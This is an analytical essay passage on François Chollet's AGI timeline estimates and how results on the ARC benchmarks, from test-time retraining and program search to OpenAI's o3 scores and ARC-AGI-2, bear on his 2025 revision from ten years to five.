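In the Patel interview, Knoop complained that companies had stopped publishing their most advanced research. Open publication had given the field the transformer, the type of network that language models use, but OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 and Google's on Gemini had left out the technical details. Chollet then made his best-known remark from the interview, that OpenAI had set back progress towards AGI by "probably like 5-10 years". He blamed the company for the end of open publication and for a burst of hype that had drawn people and money away from every other approach. He called language models "more of an off-ramp on the path to AGI".

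Chollet said that about a thousand times fewer people worked on AI in 2015 or 2016, but that progress was faster then because they explored more directions. He also said the big labs had tried ARC and kept quiet about their bad results.

Chollet thought language models could help in building AGI, though people often take his off-ramp remark to mean they are useless for it. In the same interview he said that intelligence without a large memory to draw on would not be very useful, that language models had supplied the memory, and that a winning ARC system would probably use some aspects of them. His complaint was mainly about where researchers were putting their effort. His estimate of how long this delayed AGI is a guess, since it assumes the same researchers would otherwise have found more productive work. Some of the hype also helped, because it funded the memory he said AGI would need.

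The five to ten years are Chollet's estimate of the delay, not of the time left until AGI. The numbers in his 2025 revision make the two easy to confuse. Afifi-Sabet, in *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet*, correctly reads the figure as a setback, but he also calls Chollet's belief that language models bring AGI no closer "steadfast", a description the 2025 revision makes doubtful.

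If AGI would not have existed by 2024 in any case, a delay of five to ten years puts it no earlier than 2029 to 2034. The length of the delay also suggests that Chollet thought the missing part was big. A commenter on *Thoughts on Francois Chollet's belief that LLMs are far away* argues that the claim of so long a delay makes no sense unless he expects the missing part to be a major obstacle. That seems right, because if the part were easy, some lab would have added it without losing much time.

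Chollet did not give a number of years until AGI in either the interview or the keynote. In the keynote he said it was "still a pretty long way off", and he made fun of how people in February 2023 had talked as if it were a couple of years away. The 2023 slides end with quotations from two founders of AI. Marvin Minsky predicted in 1970 that a machine with average human intelligence would exist in three to eight years, and John McCarthy remarked in 2006 that human-level AI was harder than it had seemed in 1955. But Chollet also told Patel that whoever merged deep learning with program search would make the most progress towards "near-term AGI", a phrase that fits poorly with the view that AGI was a long way off. The figure of about ten years comes from his own recollection in August 2025, and nothing he said in the interview or the keynote confirms or contradicts it.

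### What he committed himself to

Patel asked Chollet what the unreleased GPT-5 would have to do to convince him that it was on the path to AGI. Chollet said he would need to see "a critical mass of cases" in which a model adapted on the fly to a task that was truly novel given its training data. He would apply the same standard to any AI technique. The condition is sensible but hard to check, because he didn't say how many cases would be enough, and outsiders can't tell whether a task is novel to a model without knowing its training data, which the labs had stopped disclosing.

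Chollet gave a more definite answer about ARC. Patel asked whether a score of 80% by the biggest language model a year later would mean that such models were on track for AGI. Chollet was "pretty skeptical" that one would score that high by then, though he didn't rule it out. Knoop also expected ARC to remain unsolved for years. They were talking about any language model, not only contest entries, which had to run offline on one modest chip and finish 100 puzzles in 12 hours. But neither Patel nor Chollet said which set of puzzles would count, or how much a company could spend on running the model.

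When Patel put the question again, Chollet said that a model which reached 80% would "quite possibly" be on track, though he would like it to have been trained only on core knowledge. Patel started to object that children come with whatever is in their genes, and Chollet relaxed the condition to require only that the training not deliberately anticipate the test. No model trained on the whole web could have met the strict version. The public puzzles were on GitHub, and he assumed that the models had seen them. He would accept a language model that wrote and ran Python programs to solve the puzzles, and developers could give it a little practice to teach it core knowledge. He considered it cheating to generate millions of puzzles in the hope of covering the hidden ones.

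In 2020 he had told Fridman that machines would be close to human level in fluid intelligence by the time they matched people on ARC. In 2024 he told Patel that a system which solved ARC honestly would not necessarily be AGI but would probably be "a huge milestone" on the way, because it could write a program from two or three examples. The two statements are compatible, but by 2024 he was paying much more attention to how a system got its score. He had good reason to, since he had seen how flaws in the test could inflate results, and he told Patel that some puzzles resembled one another or things already online. This closer attention also gave him more room to discount a high score, a choice he began to face within months with OpenAI's reasoning models.

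Meanwhile, he still described language models as barely intelligent. He told Carroll that their intelligence was above zero but "extremely low", and far below that of his three-year-old, who could design and build new Lego cars after seeing about five. In November 2024, the notes to MLST's podcast interview *Pattern Recognition vs True Intelligence* gave his estimate as "near-zero intelligence".

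His other firm prediction was that there would be more software engineers in five years than in 2024. He argued that nobody would need them if models could solve unfamiliar programming problems. When Patel asked how soon a manager would notice that a language model had replaced a newly hired programmer, Chollet said "probably on the first day". But the link between what models can do and the number of engineers is weak. Cheaper software might increase the demand for people to specify and check it, so the number could rise even if models wrote most of the code. It could also fall in a recession while the models stayed the same. The prediction can be checked in June 2029.

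## The results on ARC between June 2024 and mid-2025

In June 2024 Jack Cole's small language model had the best score on ARC's hidden puzzles, about 35%. Six months later an OpenAI model scored 87.5%. The successful systems of that period differed greatly, but they all did a lot of work on each puzzle after receiving it, which Chollet had said language models did not do.

Scores depend on which puzzles a system faces. By mid-2024, ARC-AGI-1 had 400 easy public puzzles for practice, 400 harder public ones, and two hidden sets of 100, one private and one semi-private. ARC Prize uses the private set for contest entries that run offline. It uses the semi-private set to test commercial models, which means sending the puzzles to the companies' servers, so they could leak. Systems score higher on the public puzzles than on the hidden ones. According to ARC Prize's *Introducing the ARC-AGI Public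 Leaderboard*, the program that won the 2020 contest solved 39% of the harder public puzzles but only 17% of the semi-private ones.

### Retraining a model on every puzzle

The easiest way to follow Cole's method is through a small puzzle from ARC Prize's guide, in which one coloured cell spreads over the whole grid. In the three demonstrations, that cell is a 1 at the top left, a 4 at the bottom left and a 6 at the bottom left. In the test grid, it is an 8 at the bottom right.

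Before the test, the developer trains the model on a huge number of ARC-like puzzles. Chollet told Patel that Cole's model had seen millions of generated ones. When a new puzzle arrives, the system turns its demonstrations into practice problems. It can hide the third demonstration's output, for instance, and have the model predict it from the other two. It multiplies these problems by rotating and reflecting the grids and swapping the colours. The system then briefly trains the model on them by gradient descent, which adapts it to this puzzle alone. The adapted model draws the missing output directly, and the system discards it before the next puzzle.

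In the original demonstrations the colour is always on the left, so "copy the left-hand column" gives the right output every time. When the puzzle is turned upside down, the colour is always on the right. Only a rule that ignores position fits every version, so retraining on the rotated puzzles pushes the model towards filling the grid with whatever colour is there, which gives four 8s. But part of that push comes from the developer, who chose to include rotated puzzles in the retraining. Rotation helps less when direction matters, as in a puzzle where objects fall to the bottom of the grid.

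Cole's system also voted. It answered several rotated and recoloured versions of the test grid, reversed the changes, and chose the most common answer.

Chollet said that without the retraining the system would score 1 or 2%. *Don't throw the baby out with the bathwater* (Cole and Mohamed Osman, 2025) reports that voting raised accuracy on the private set 2.6-fold and that retraining raised it a further threefold. If those factors apply to the system that scored 35%, it would have scored about 12% with voting alone and 4 or 5% with neither. These estimates are consistent with *ARC Prize 2024* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2024), which reports that no system that predicted the grid with fixed weights had passed 11%. So Chollet somewhat exaggerated the effect of retraining alone, but he was right that models with fixed weights scored far below the best systems.

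### Writing thousands of programs

In June 2024, soon after the prize opened, Ryan Greenblatt, an engineer at Redwood Research, had OpenAI's GPT-4o write thousands of Python programs for each puzzle. He ran every program on the demonstrations, had GPT-4o try to repair the most promising failures, and used the best programs to produce the answer. ARC Prize verified his score at 43% on the semi-private puzzles, where GPT-4o had scored 5% when asked for the answers directly, and 42% on the harder public ones.

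For the small puzzle, GPT-4o might write a program that copies the top left cell everywhere. This program reproduces the first demonstration but fails on the second, so it is eliminated. A program that looks for the one colour present passes all three demonstrations, but so does a program that reads the left-hand column. Running programs on the demonstrations can't separate two rules that both fit them, so the method needs another way to choose, such as taking the answer that most of the remaining programs give.

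Greenblatt found that accuracy rose by a roughly constant amount each time he doubled the number of programs. He used 2,048 for the 43% result. Chollet and colleagues estimated that the same method would reach 85% with about 100 million programs per puzzle, or about sixteen more doublings, at a cost of several million dollars for 100 puzzles. They didn't consider this practical. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o1 Results on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) contrasts the method with how people work, seeing a handful of possible rules and checking them.

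Both sides of the June argument could cite this result as support. Greenblatt had combined a language model with program search, as Chollet had been recommending for years, and the score rose more than eightfold. But GPT-4o was an ordinary language model, and it evidently had enough knowledge to solve 43% of the puzzles when it had many guesses and a way to check them, far more than one would expect from its 5% score.

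### The 2024 contest

The Kaggle contest ended on 10 November 2024, with 1,430 teams entered. Limits on hardware and time held each entry to about $10 of computing. Cole's team, MindsAI, reached 55.5% on the private puzzles but could not win a prize because it chose not to publish its code. The ARChitects won first place with 53.5%. They retrained an 8-billion-parameter model on each puzzle and preferred answers that stayed the same when they rotated or recoloured the puzzle.

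ARC Prize ran a second leaderboard for entries that used commercial models over the internet, with a spending limit of $10,000. The winner, Jeremy Berman, explains in *How I came in first on ARC-AGI-Pub using Sonnet 3.5* that he had read Greenblatt's account and wondered how much further the same kind of model could go. He scored 53.6% by having Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet write programs and improve them over successive generations. The ARChitects got almost exactly the same score for $10, about a thousandth of Berman's limit. Chollet and colleagues concluded that better algorithms mattered a lot and that beating ARC might not take massive computing power.

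They also found that direct prediction and program search tend to solve different puzzles. The best entries that used only one method scored around 40%, and all the top entries combined the two.

In the same report, Chollet and his colleagues found that 49% of the private puzzles had been solved by at least one team in the 2020 contest, nearly always by brute force, with a computer trying one combination of simple operations after another. Nearly half of the test could therefore be solved with almost no intelligence, which makes the rise from 33% to 55.5% in a year look less impressive. The same 100 private puzzles had also been used in four contests, and entrants had received about 10,000 scores on them, each of which revealed a little about the hidden set.

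The report, which describes the position on 5 December 2024, concludes that the benchmark's survival for five months with a $600,000 grand prize unclaimed was "strong evidence that the solution does not yet exist". It also forecasts that every leading AI system would adopt test-time search within 12 to 24 months. On 20 December OpenAI announced o3, which Chollet believed used test-time search.

### o1, and a cool reception

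OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1-preview, did little better on ARC than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. ARC Prize tested o1-preview within a day of its release in September 2024. It scored 18% on the semi-private puzzles, against 14% for Claude, and both scored 21% on the harder public ones. o1-preview took about four minutes per puzzle, and Claude took about 20 seconds.

ARC Prize described o1 as a move from memorising answers to memorising reasoning. OpenAI had generated many artificial reasoning chains and trained the model on them, so in ARC Prize's view o1 still worked by fitting a curve to its training data, which now included the steps as well as the answers. That would explain why o1 did so well in mathematics and programming contests, where the same types of reasoning recur, but only modestly on ARC.

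In the same post, however, ARC Prize thought that a model that generates intermediate steps for each puzzle can combine things it has learned, and that this "genuinely unlocks greater generalization", much as retraining did for MindsAI. ARC Prize had therefore already identified in September the mechanism that Chollet would praise in December, but expected it to be limited.

### The o3 preview

On 20 December 2024, ARC Prize presented results for o3, an unreleased OpenAI model. OpenAI had asked for tests at two settings. The model made six attempts, or samples, at each puzzle in the cheaper setting and 1,024 in the more expensive one. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) gives the results, along with cost estimates that ARC Prize has since revised.

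| | Low compute | High compute |
|---|---|---|
| Samples per puzzle | 6 | 1,024 |
| Score, 100 semi-private puzzles | 75.7% | 87.5% |
| Score, 400 harder public puzzles | 82.8% | 91.5% |
| Text generated per semi-private puzzle | 335,000 tokens | 57 million tokens |
| Time per semi-private puzzle | 1.3 minutes | 13.8 minutes |
| Estimated cost per semi-private puzzle | $26 | $4,560 |

On the semi-private puzzles, each sample used about 56,000 tokens (words or parts of words) at both settings, so the extra money paid for more samples, not longer ones. At the estimated prices, the high setting cost about $453,000 more than the low one for 100 puzzles and solved 12 more, or nearly $38,000 per additional puzzle solved. ARC Prize had paid people about $5 per puzzle.

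The dollar figures are rough estimates. OpenAI never sold this model, so ARC Prize multiplied the number of tokens it used by the price of another OpenAI model, and the choice of model changes the estimate by a factor of ten. On the day of the announcement, the low setting was priced at $6,677 for the 400 public puzzles, or about $17 each (Willison, 2024, *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB*). ARC Prize gave no price for the high setting and said only that it used 172 times as much computing. In March 2025 ARC Prize switched to the price of a more expensive model, which put the low setting at $200 a puzzle. *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) gives $200 a puzzle for the low setting and $20,000 for the high setting. The figures in the table date from December 2025.

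OpenAI told ARC Prize that it had trained o3 on 75% of the public training set, or 300 of the 400 easy puzzles, and gave no further details. Those puzzles are meant for training, and every serious contest entrant had used them along with many artificial ones. But nobody had tested a version of o3 without this training, so Chollet could not say how much it contributed to the score. He also pointed out that a large combination of low-compute Kaggle entries could now score 81% on the private puzzles, so ARC-AGI-1 was close to the end of its usefulness regardless of o3's result.

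### How a search over reasoning chains might work

OpenAI had not explained how o3 worked, and Chollet described his account as speculation. He thought the model searched through possible chains of reasoning, perhaps as DeepMind's AlphaZero searches through possible moves in a board game, while a second model rated how promising each chain was. Each chain is in effect a program in ordinary language, which the model writes and carries out.

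On the small puzzle, such a chain might start with the idea that the colour in the top left corner spreads. The model finds that corner empty in the second demonstration and drops the idea. It then tries the left-hand column, which fits all three demonstrations, but that column is empty in the test grid, so the output would be blank. In a good chain, the model takes this as a warning and backtracks to a rule about the only colour present, whereas in a poor one it writes four 0s and stops. With 1,024 samples instead of six, at least one chain is much more likely to contain the right idea, although the system still has to recognise which one.

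Chollet saw two weaknesses in o3 compared with the machine he had in mind. First, a model has to judge whether the rule in a reasoning chain fits, and it can be wrong, especially on unfamiliar material. Greenblatt's method tests a Python program by running it, so the result is certain. Second, he objected that o3 depended on reasoning chains that human experts had written and labelled, whereas AlphaZero taught itself by playing. This objection fits poorly with ARC Prize's own description of o1 three months earlier, in which OpenAI generated most of the chains artificially and rewarded the ones that worked.

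### What Chollet wrote that day

Chollet called o3's result "a surprising and important step-function increase in AI capabilities". He said it was a real breakthrough and not just brute force, that o3 could adapt to tasks it had never met, and that it was arguably close to human level on ARC. Six months earlier he had told Patel he doubted a language model would reach 80% within a year, but he now wrote that "all intuition about AI capabilities will need to get updated for o3".

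His explanation kept most of his June argument. The older models could only fetch stored programs, he wrote, while the "o series" could also recombine them into new ones. He took the result as proof that "architecture is everything", since no amount of extra computing power would have raised GPT-4 to the same score.

Chollet's argument has a gap. In September, ARC Prize had concluded that o1, an earlier model in the same series as o3, did not depart from curve-fitting. OpenAI had disclosed little about its methods since then, so Chollet knew o3's score but not how the model worked. If o3 was a larger or better-trained version of o1, then either the September conclusion was wrong or improvements to the same approach had produced a different kind of system somewhere between scores of 18% and 75.7%. He may have been right to change his mind, but his reasoning was circular, because he inferred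 o3's architecture from its score and then used that architecture to explain the score.

Chollet also said that o3 was not AGI. Even at the high setting, it had failed about 34 of the 400 harder public puzzles (9%), and he said many of its failures were on very easy tasks. ARC Prize published o3's attempts and asked outsiders to work out what the failures had in common. He expected o3 to score below 30% on the forthcoming ARC-AGI-2 even with heavy computing, while a smart person would score over 95% without practice. He also proposed that AGI will have arrived when nobody can think up tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI, a test that does not depend on any one benchmark.

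He gave no date for that. The nearest he came was to predict that the price of o3's abilities would fall quickly over the following months and years, and to tell readers to plan for them to compete with human work "within a fairly short timeline".

### The o3 that people could use

OpenAI released o3 on 16 April 2025, and the public version scored much lower. In ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025), it reached 41% on the semi-private puzzles at its low setting and 53% at medium. At the high setting, it often timed out or returned nothing, and it answered only 37 of the 100 puzzles. It got 82% of those right, but ARC Prize left the run off its leaderboard because the puzzles o3 finished first tended to be easier.

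OpenAI confirmed that this was a different model. It had less computing power for each question, could handle images, and was tuned for chat. OpenAI also said it had not trained this version directly on ARC, though some of the public puzzles had probably reached it through the web. Because these changes came together, nobody outside the company can tell how much of the drop from 75.7% to 53% came from the lack of direct ARC training and how much from the reduced computing power.

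The lower score is in some ways better evidence of progress than the higher one. A general-purpose product, without special preparation, had matched the score of the ARChitects, whose system was built solely to solve these puzzles. It did so at ordinary prices, a couple of dollars per puzzle on the harder ARC-AGI-2. Its score was also well above the 30% or so that, according to ARC Prize, models producing a single chain of reasoning usually could not exceed. ARC Prize doubted that scaling up older models could explain the gain, but acknowledged that without details from OpenAI it could only guess at the cause.

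### Fifty thousand times more pre-training

The result Chollet cites most often against scaling is how little base language models had improved on ARC. These models have been through pre-training but not the later training in reasoning. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2* web page, there was little progress on ARC-AGI-1 until late 2024, despite a 50,000-fold increase in the scale of base models. In a June 2025 talk, summarised in The Decoder's *François Chollet on the end of scaling*, he gave the example of GPT-4.5, which was far larger than its predecessors but still scored only about 10%.

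ARC Prize measured GPT-4.5 at 10.3% on the semi-private puzzles, at a cost of 29 cents per puzzle. GPT-3 had scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o 5% in 2024.

The 50,000 figure is harder to check. Chollet and colleagues give "more than 10,000x" for the period from 2020 to early 2024. Both figures could be right if the following year added a factor of five, but neither source includes the calculation. If the increase was 50,000-fold, a gain of ten points is about two points for every tenfold increase. If it was only 10,000-fold, the rate would still be under three.

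His comparison with people, however, overstates how well they do. According to The Decoder's summary, humans consistently score above 95%. Two early testers scored roughly that on the private set, but the average in LeGris and Vong's study of the harder public puzzles was 64%. GPT-4.5 still trailed a typical person by more than 50 points.

Size did not reliably predict the ranking even among plain models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which came out before GPT-4.5, beat it with a score of 14%. OpenAI's small reasoning model, o3-mini, scored about 35% at its high setting for 41 cents a puzzle. Training in reasoning had produced more than three times GPT-4.5's score for slightly more money per puzzle.

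These numbers are good evidence for Chollet's conclusion that pre-training was not enough, but much weaker evidence on whether it was necessary. Greenblatt's method works only if a model can write plausible Python, and Chollet and colleagues date efficient program search on ARC to 2023, when language models became good at code. Finding out what scale contributed to o3 would require giving a small and a large base model the same training in reasoning and comparing them on ARC. Cole's result with a 240-million-parameter model suggests that a small model can do well on ARC, but only after training on millions of practice puzzles of exactly the right kind.

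### The first scores on ARC-AGI-2

ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-2 on 24 March 2025. It kept the same format, but the designers had removed every puzzle that a 2020 entry had solved and added new ones aimed at reasoning models' weaknesses. ARC Prize had found that these models could reliably discover a single rule that applied to the whole grid, but had trouble with three things.

The models struggled with symbols. In one puzzle, small rectangles with different numbers of holes act as a key, and each larger shape takes the colour of the rectangle with the same number of holes. The models looked for symmetries and connecting lines but never treated the rectangles as a key. They also struggled when several rules interacted, such as when the solver must crop the grid to a frame, resize the coloured objects and fit each into the hole that matches its shape. Rules that depended on context were also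 difficult, such as when shapes stack on the left or right depending on the colour of their outlines.

| System | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average person | 64.2% | 60% | $17 |
| o3 (medium) | 53.0% | 3.0% | $2.52 |
| ARChitects, 2024 winners | 56.0% | 2.5% | $0.25 |
| o4-mini (medium) | 41.8% | 2.4% | $0.23 |
| 2020 contest winner | 17.0% | 1.6% | not reported |
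| GPT-4.5 | 10.3% | 0.0% | $0.29 |

The scores for the two o-series models and the two contest winners are from Chollet and colleagues, as of 14 May 2025. The other two rows are from ARC Prize's launch post. The human cost includes a fee for turning up, but ARC Prize thinks people would do the work for $2 to $5.

Chollet and his colleagues treat ARC-AGI-2 scores under 5% as noise. The test had 120 semi-private puzzles, so o3's 3% means it solved three or four, one or two more than a brute-force program from 2020. The same two systems had been 36 points apart on ARC-AGI-1. The score for o3-mini was 0.0% in the March table and 3.0% in the May one, which suggests that such small differences mean little.

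The o3 preview was never tested on ARC-AGI-2. Based on its results on the puzzles carried over from ARC-AGI-1, ARC Prize estimated that it would score about 4% at the low setting. It thought the high setting might reach 15 to 20%, at a cost of thousands of dollars per puzzle. Chollet's December guess of under 30% was therefore reasonable, and if anything too high.

At the launch, ARC Prize described systems like the o3 preview as having gone from "zero to one" in fluid intelligence, meaning that they had some but used it very inefficiently and still needed a lot of human supervision in training before they could adapt to a new field. The opening scores support the claim of inefficiency. They are weaker evidence of how much was still missing, because the designers had studied what reasoning models got wrong and written puzzles accordingly, so those models would start near zero. By Chollet's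 December criterion, the scores are a fair demonstration that AGI had not arrived, since people could still solve the puzzles and machines could not. They don't show how long that would last, and *ARC Prize 2025* records that the best entry had reached 24% by the end of the 2025 contest.

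## The August 2025 revision from ten years to five, and whether his reasons support it

In August 2025, in a new conversation with Patel, Chollet said that AGI was "five-ish" years away and recalled that his estimate a year earlier had been "ten years-ish". It was an odd time for him to become more optimistic, because reasoning models had just scored about 3% on ARC-AGI-2 and he was still telling audiences how much they lacked.

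Chollet shortened his estimate because models had begun to adapt at test time, which he took as a sign of fluid intelligence. On the Dwarkesh Podcast in June 2024, he had said that adaptation to novel tasks would change his mind about language models. Because he had set this condition in advance, it is harder to accuse him of following fashion.

### Signs of the change before August

Chollet's opinion of the technology shifted in December 2024, when he welcomed o3, eight months before he mentioned a new date. He gave most of his reasons for the August figure in a talk at AI Startup School in San Francisco on 16 June 2025, *The ARC Prize & How We Get to AGI*. According to Summify's automated summary, he said that scaling existing models would not be enough, and that test-time adaptation was a significant shift and showed promise for fluid intelligence. He also said that people combine two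 types of abstraction, one intuitive and one closer to programming, and that AI would need both. Systems using test-time adaptation were still well below human level on ARC-AGI-2, so by June he had made both the case for a shorter estimate and the main argument against shortening it too far.

He may have already revised the number privately in December. He may also have waited to see whether o3 was a one-off. By August he had more evidence, because the public version of o3 had scored 53% on ARC-AGI-1 without the enormous amount of computing the preview used. Waiting would make the revision better founded, since in December he was relying on a single unreleased model and had to guess how it worked.

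When Chollet halved his estimate, he still thought that bigger base models would not produce AGI. In *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence*, a talk for a workshop at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference, he held that large-scale pre-training "has plateaued on true generalization" (Chollet, 2025). He had conceded only part of the argument of June 2024, in that he no longer thought the missing ability was so far away.

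### How far the date moved

Ten years from mid-2024 is 2034, and five years from August 2025 is August 2030. Chollet's estimate fell by five years, but the predicted date moved only four years earlier because a year had passed. If he had learned nothing during that year, his new estimate should have been about nine years.

Both figures are rough, and Chollet gave the older one from memory. If "ten years-ish" meant eight to twelve years and "five-ish" meant four to six, his predicted date moved earlier by one to seven years.

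A single middle date also leaves out most of what a forecast implies. Suppose that from August 2025 AGI has the same chance of arriving each year, as long as it has not already arrived. This is an illustration, not Chollet's forecast, and he may well picture the odds differently. An even chance of AGI within nine years would then require a yearly chance of about 7.4%, since 0.926^9 is about 0.5. An even chance within five years would require about 12.9%.

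| Chance of AGI by the end of | Middle date August 2034 | Middle date August 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 17% | 28% |
| 2030 | 34% | 53% |
| 2034 | 51% | 73% |
| 2040 | 69% | 88% |

On these assumptions, the revision raises the chance of AGI by the end of 2030 from about one in three to slightly more than one in two. That is a big change, but smaller than the drop from ten years to five suggests. Anyone who believed the older estimate already had good reason to prepare for AGI this decade. Under the newer estimate, there is still a 27% chance that AGI will not exist at the end of 2034, so its absence in 2031 would not prove Chollet wrong.

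If the chance of AGI arriving is the same every year, the estimated wait doesn't shrink as time passes. Someone who held this view in mid-2024 and put AGI ten years away would still put it ten years away in August 2025 if nothing relevant had happened, and their median date would move to 2035. On this view, the whole five-year drop in the estimate is a revision. A constant chance is a sensible model if the field is waiting for somebody to have the right idea, which might happen in any year, but a countdown fits better if researchers know what has to be built and are working through it.

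In March 2026, Chollet suggested that the core of an AGI might be a program of fewer than 10,000 lines, working on a large store of knowledge. If so, most of the remaining time will be spent searching for the right short program, and nobody can say how long that will take. But he also expects further weaknesses in AI systems to turn up in a fairly regular order, each with a new version of ARC.

### The March 2026 restatement

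He repeated the date seven months later on Lightcone, a podcast from the start-up investor Y Combinator. The episode, *How François Chollet Is Building A New Path To AGI* (27 March 2026), opens with the question "AGI by 2030?". Chollet's answer was 2030 or the early 2030s, around the time ARC Prize would be releasing ARC-AGI-6 or 7.

Summify's automated summary of the episode gives his prediction as AGI "by 2030" in one place and "as early as 2030" in another. The first makes 2030 a deadline, and the second makes it the earliest likely date. His mention of the early 2030s fits the second better, and is perhaps a little more cautious than his "five-ish" years in August. In any case, he did not push the date back as time passed, since 2030 was about four years away in March 2026.

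Chollet's reference to ARC-AGI-6 or 7 gives a rough check on his date. ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025 and ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026. At one version a year, ARC-AGI-6 would appear in 2029 and ARC-AGI-7 in 2030. At one every eighteen months, they would appear in September 2030 and March 2032. Both schedules are compatible with his five-year estimate, so the two parts of his answer are at least consistent.

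One of his later posts predicts a change in how scientists work, though people could easily mistake it for a new AGI date. In September 2026 he returned to a 2021 thread in which he had predicted that almost every branch of science would become a branch of computer science over the next 10 to 20 years, and said this was "looking obvious by the day". Elon Musk called the timeline conservative and replied that AI would "beat all fields" by the end of 2027 or in 2028. But as The Free Press Journal's *Elon Musk Says AI Could Master Every Field By 2028* (2026) explains, Chollet was comparing science with companies such as Walmart and FedEx, which came to depend on software while they went on running shops and delivering parcels. His window of 2031 to 2041 for this change would be compatible with AGI in 2030, in 2040 or not at all.

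### Whether one early arrival shortens the whole path

Suppose AGI requires several missing abilities that different groups can work on at the same time. AGI then arrives when the slowest group finishes. In an invented schedule, researchers expect test-time adaptation in 2034, lasting memory in 2033 and skilful exploration of new environments in 2031. If adaptation arrives ten years early, the date for AGI moves by only one year, to 2033, because memory is still missing until then. The date would move by four years only if the other abilities were already expected by 2030.

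If the abilities have to come one after another, the early arrival of adaptation saves the time the field had expected to spend on it. To justify his revision, Chollet would then have had to expect adaptation to take about four years longer than it did. Whether or not the abilities have to come in sequence, his revision makes sense only if he had thought adaptation was the main obstacle.

In June 2024, Chollet's date differed from those of Patel's optimistic friends mainly because they thought developers could add the missing ability to a language model fairly easily, and he thought it would be harder. Six months later OpenAI announced a model that appeared to have that ability and was built largely in the way the friends expected. It was reasonable for Chollet to move towards their dates, and by going from nine remaining years to five he moved roughly halfway to a friend who expected AGI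 in one or two.

The surprise also gave him a reason to doubt the rest of his schedule. He had doubted that a language model would reach 80% on ARC within a year, and one did so in half that time. If he had overestimated the difficulty of the part he considered hardest, he might have overestimated the others too. This is a fair argument for shortening every estimate on the list, although it rests on one error. Chollet had also seen people make the opposite mistake with driverless cars, where early progress was fast and the last part was slow.

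The large labs' heavy spending after o3 on systems that search and adapt gives his five-year estimate some further support. On Chollet's own theory, this work should recover some of the five to ten years by which he said OpenAI had set the field back. He did not give this as a reason, but it follows from his earlier claims, and an industry-wide shift in effort could plausibly bring AGI forward by several years.

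It is harder to argue that the hard part was finished. ARC Prize itself thought the o3 preview used its fluid intelligence very inefficiently, so by Chollet's own standard it had only part of what he was looking for. In his favour, engineers are usually better at improving something that half works than at inventing it, but he was still counting on improvements that nobody had yet made.

### What he thought was still missing

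Chollet listed several abilities that AI systems lacked. His NeurIPS abstract called for new ways to measure how well they infer rules, explore unfamiliar environments and acquire skills as efficiently as people do. ARC-AGI-1 and 2 mostly test whether a system can infer rules. ARC-AGI-3 tests exploration by putting the system in small video-game-like worlds with no instructions. The system has to try things out, learn how the world works, work out what the goal is and plan a way to reach it. ARC Prize then compares how many actions it took with how many a person needs.

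His March 2026 forecast that AGI would arrive around ARC-AGI-6 or 7 implies an even longer list of gaps. ARC Prize makes a new version when it can find tasks that ordinary people do easily and machines do badly. So he was expecting it to find three or four more such gaps after ARC-AGI-3, and expecting AI developers to close all of them in four to six years. That is possible at the recent pace, but it is a different claim from the one he made in August 2025, which relied mostly on a single ability arriving early.

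The results on ARC-AGI-2 weaken the link between his reasons and his date. Scores on that version climbed steeply after August 2025, and by the following March he regarded it as saturated. He attributed the gains not to greater intelligence but to a training method that developers had already used for programming. A model makes many attempts at a problem, a computer checks each one, and training reinforces the attempts that passed. In programming, the check is a unit test, a small program that tests whether the code behaves correctly. In an ARC puzzle, the demonstrations can serve the same purpose. Models trained this way also learn to predict what code will do when it runs. Chollet said that this training makes models more useful wherever answers are easy to check, without necessarily making them smarter.

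Chollet had already drawn this distinction in February 2024, when he said that a system can be useful across a set of known situations with no intelligence at all. The programmer Simon Willison quoted the remark on his blog.

If Chollet is right about ARC-AGI-2, the biggest improvement on his own benchmark since August 2025 came from something other than the kind of progress that led him to shorten his forecast. The 2030 forecast then still rests mainly on the evidence he had when he first made it. He would also have to explain why he treats the earlier rise on ARC-AGI-1 as a new ability but the rise on ARC-AGI-2 as the product of training loops, since OpenAI had also trained o3 by reinforcement learning, and on some of the public ARC puzzles. There may well be a difference, because the public o3 was a general-purpose product and the later systems had training loops aimed at this kind of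 task. But outsiders cannot examine how either was trained, and Chollet had the same difficulty in 2024 when he tried to distinguish a reused template from a newly learned skill.

### Learning on the job

Patel, who was by then more cautious about AGI dates than many of his guests, objected that models do not learn on the job, an ability ARC does not test. A new editor makes mistakes, gets feedback, and makes fewer mistakes six months later. A language model can use a correction for the rest of a conversation, but its weights stay the same, so it starts the next conversation without it. If most of a worker's value comes from this slow improvement, a model that solves puzzles well may still be a poor employee.

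Chollet replied that a system could store what it works out as reusable abstractions and share them. The Decoder describes the design he had presented in June, which adds a lasting global library of useful building blocks to the guided program search he had long recommended. Deep learning extracts the blocks from large datasets, and the search draws on them much as a software engineer writes new code with existing tools. The system adds any useful new blocks it discovers to the library.

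The small ARC puzzle in which one coloured cell fills the whole grid shows why this could matter. A solver with 150 simple operations faces about 500 million possible chains when the solution takes four steps. Once it finds the right chain, it could identify the first three steps as a way to "find the one colour that is not background" and save them as a single operation. The next puzzle that needs this operation and one more step would then have only about 23,000 possible two-step chains, drawn from 151 operations. Every other copy of the system could use the saved operation at once, whereas a human employee cannot transfer a new skill to a colleague instantly.

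As the library grows, the solver has more combinations to search. With 10,000 saved operations there are 100 million chains of two, so the search is nearly as hard as it was without the library unless the solver can guess well which operations to try. Chollet relies on the neural network to make those guesses. His date depends on the network guessing well with a library large enough for office work, and whether it can is an open question.

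The library shows, in reply to Patel, that on-the-job learning need not be a dead end, but it gives little indication of how close such learning is. Neither Cole's retrained models nor the reasoning models that persuaded Chollet keep what they learn, so his evidence for adaptation covers only learning within a task.

The library would also work best where a machine can check the result. A program that reproduces every demonstration is worth saving. It is much less clear what the editor's system should save after a writer says a paragraph sounds stiff, or how it would confirm that it had saved the right rule. Chollet thinks current models are weakest where answers can't be checked automatically, and much of what people learn at work can't be checked that way.

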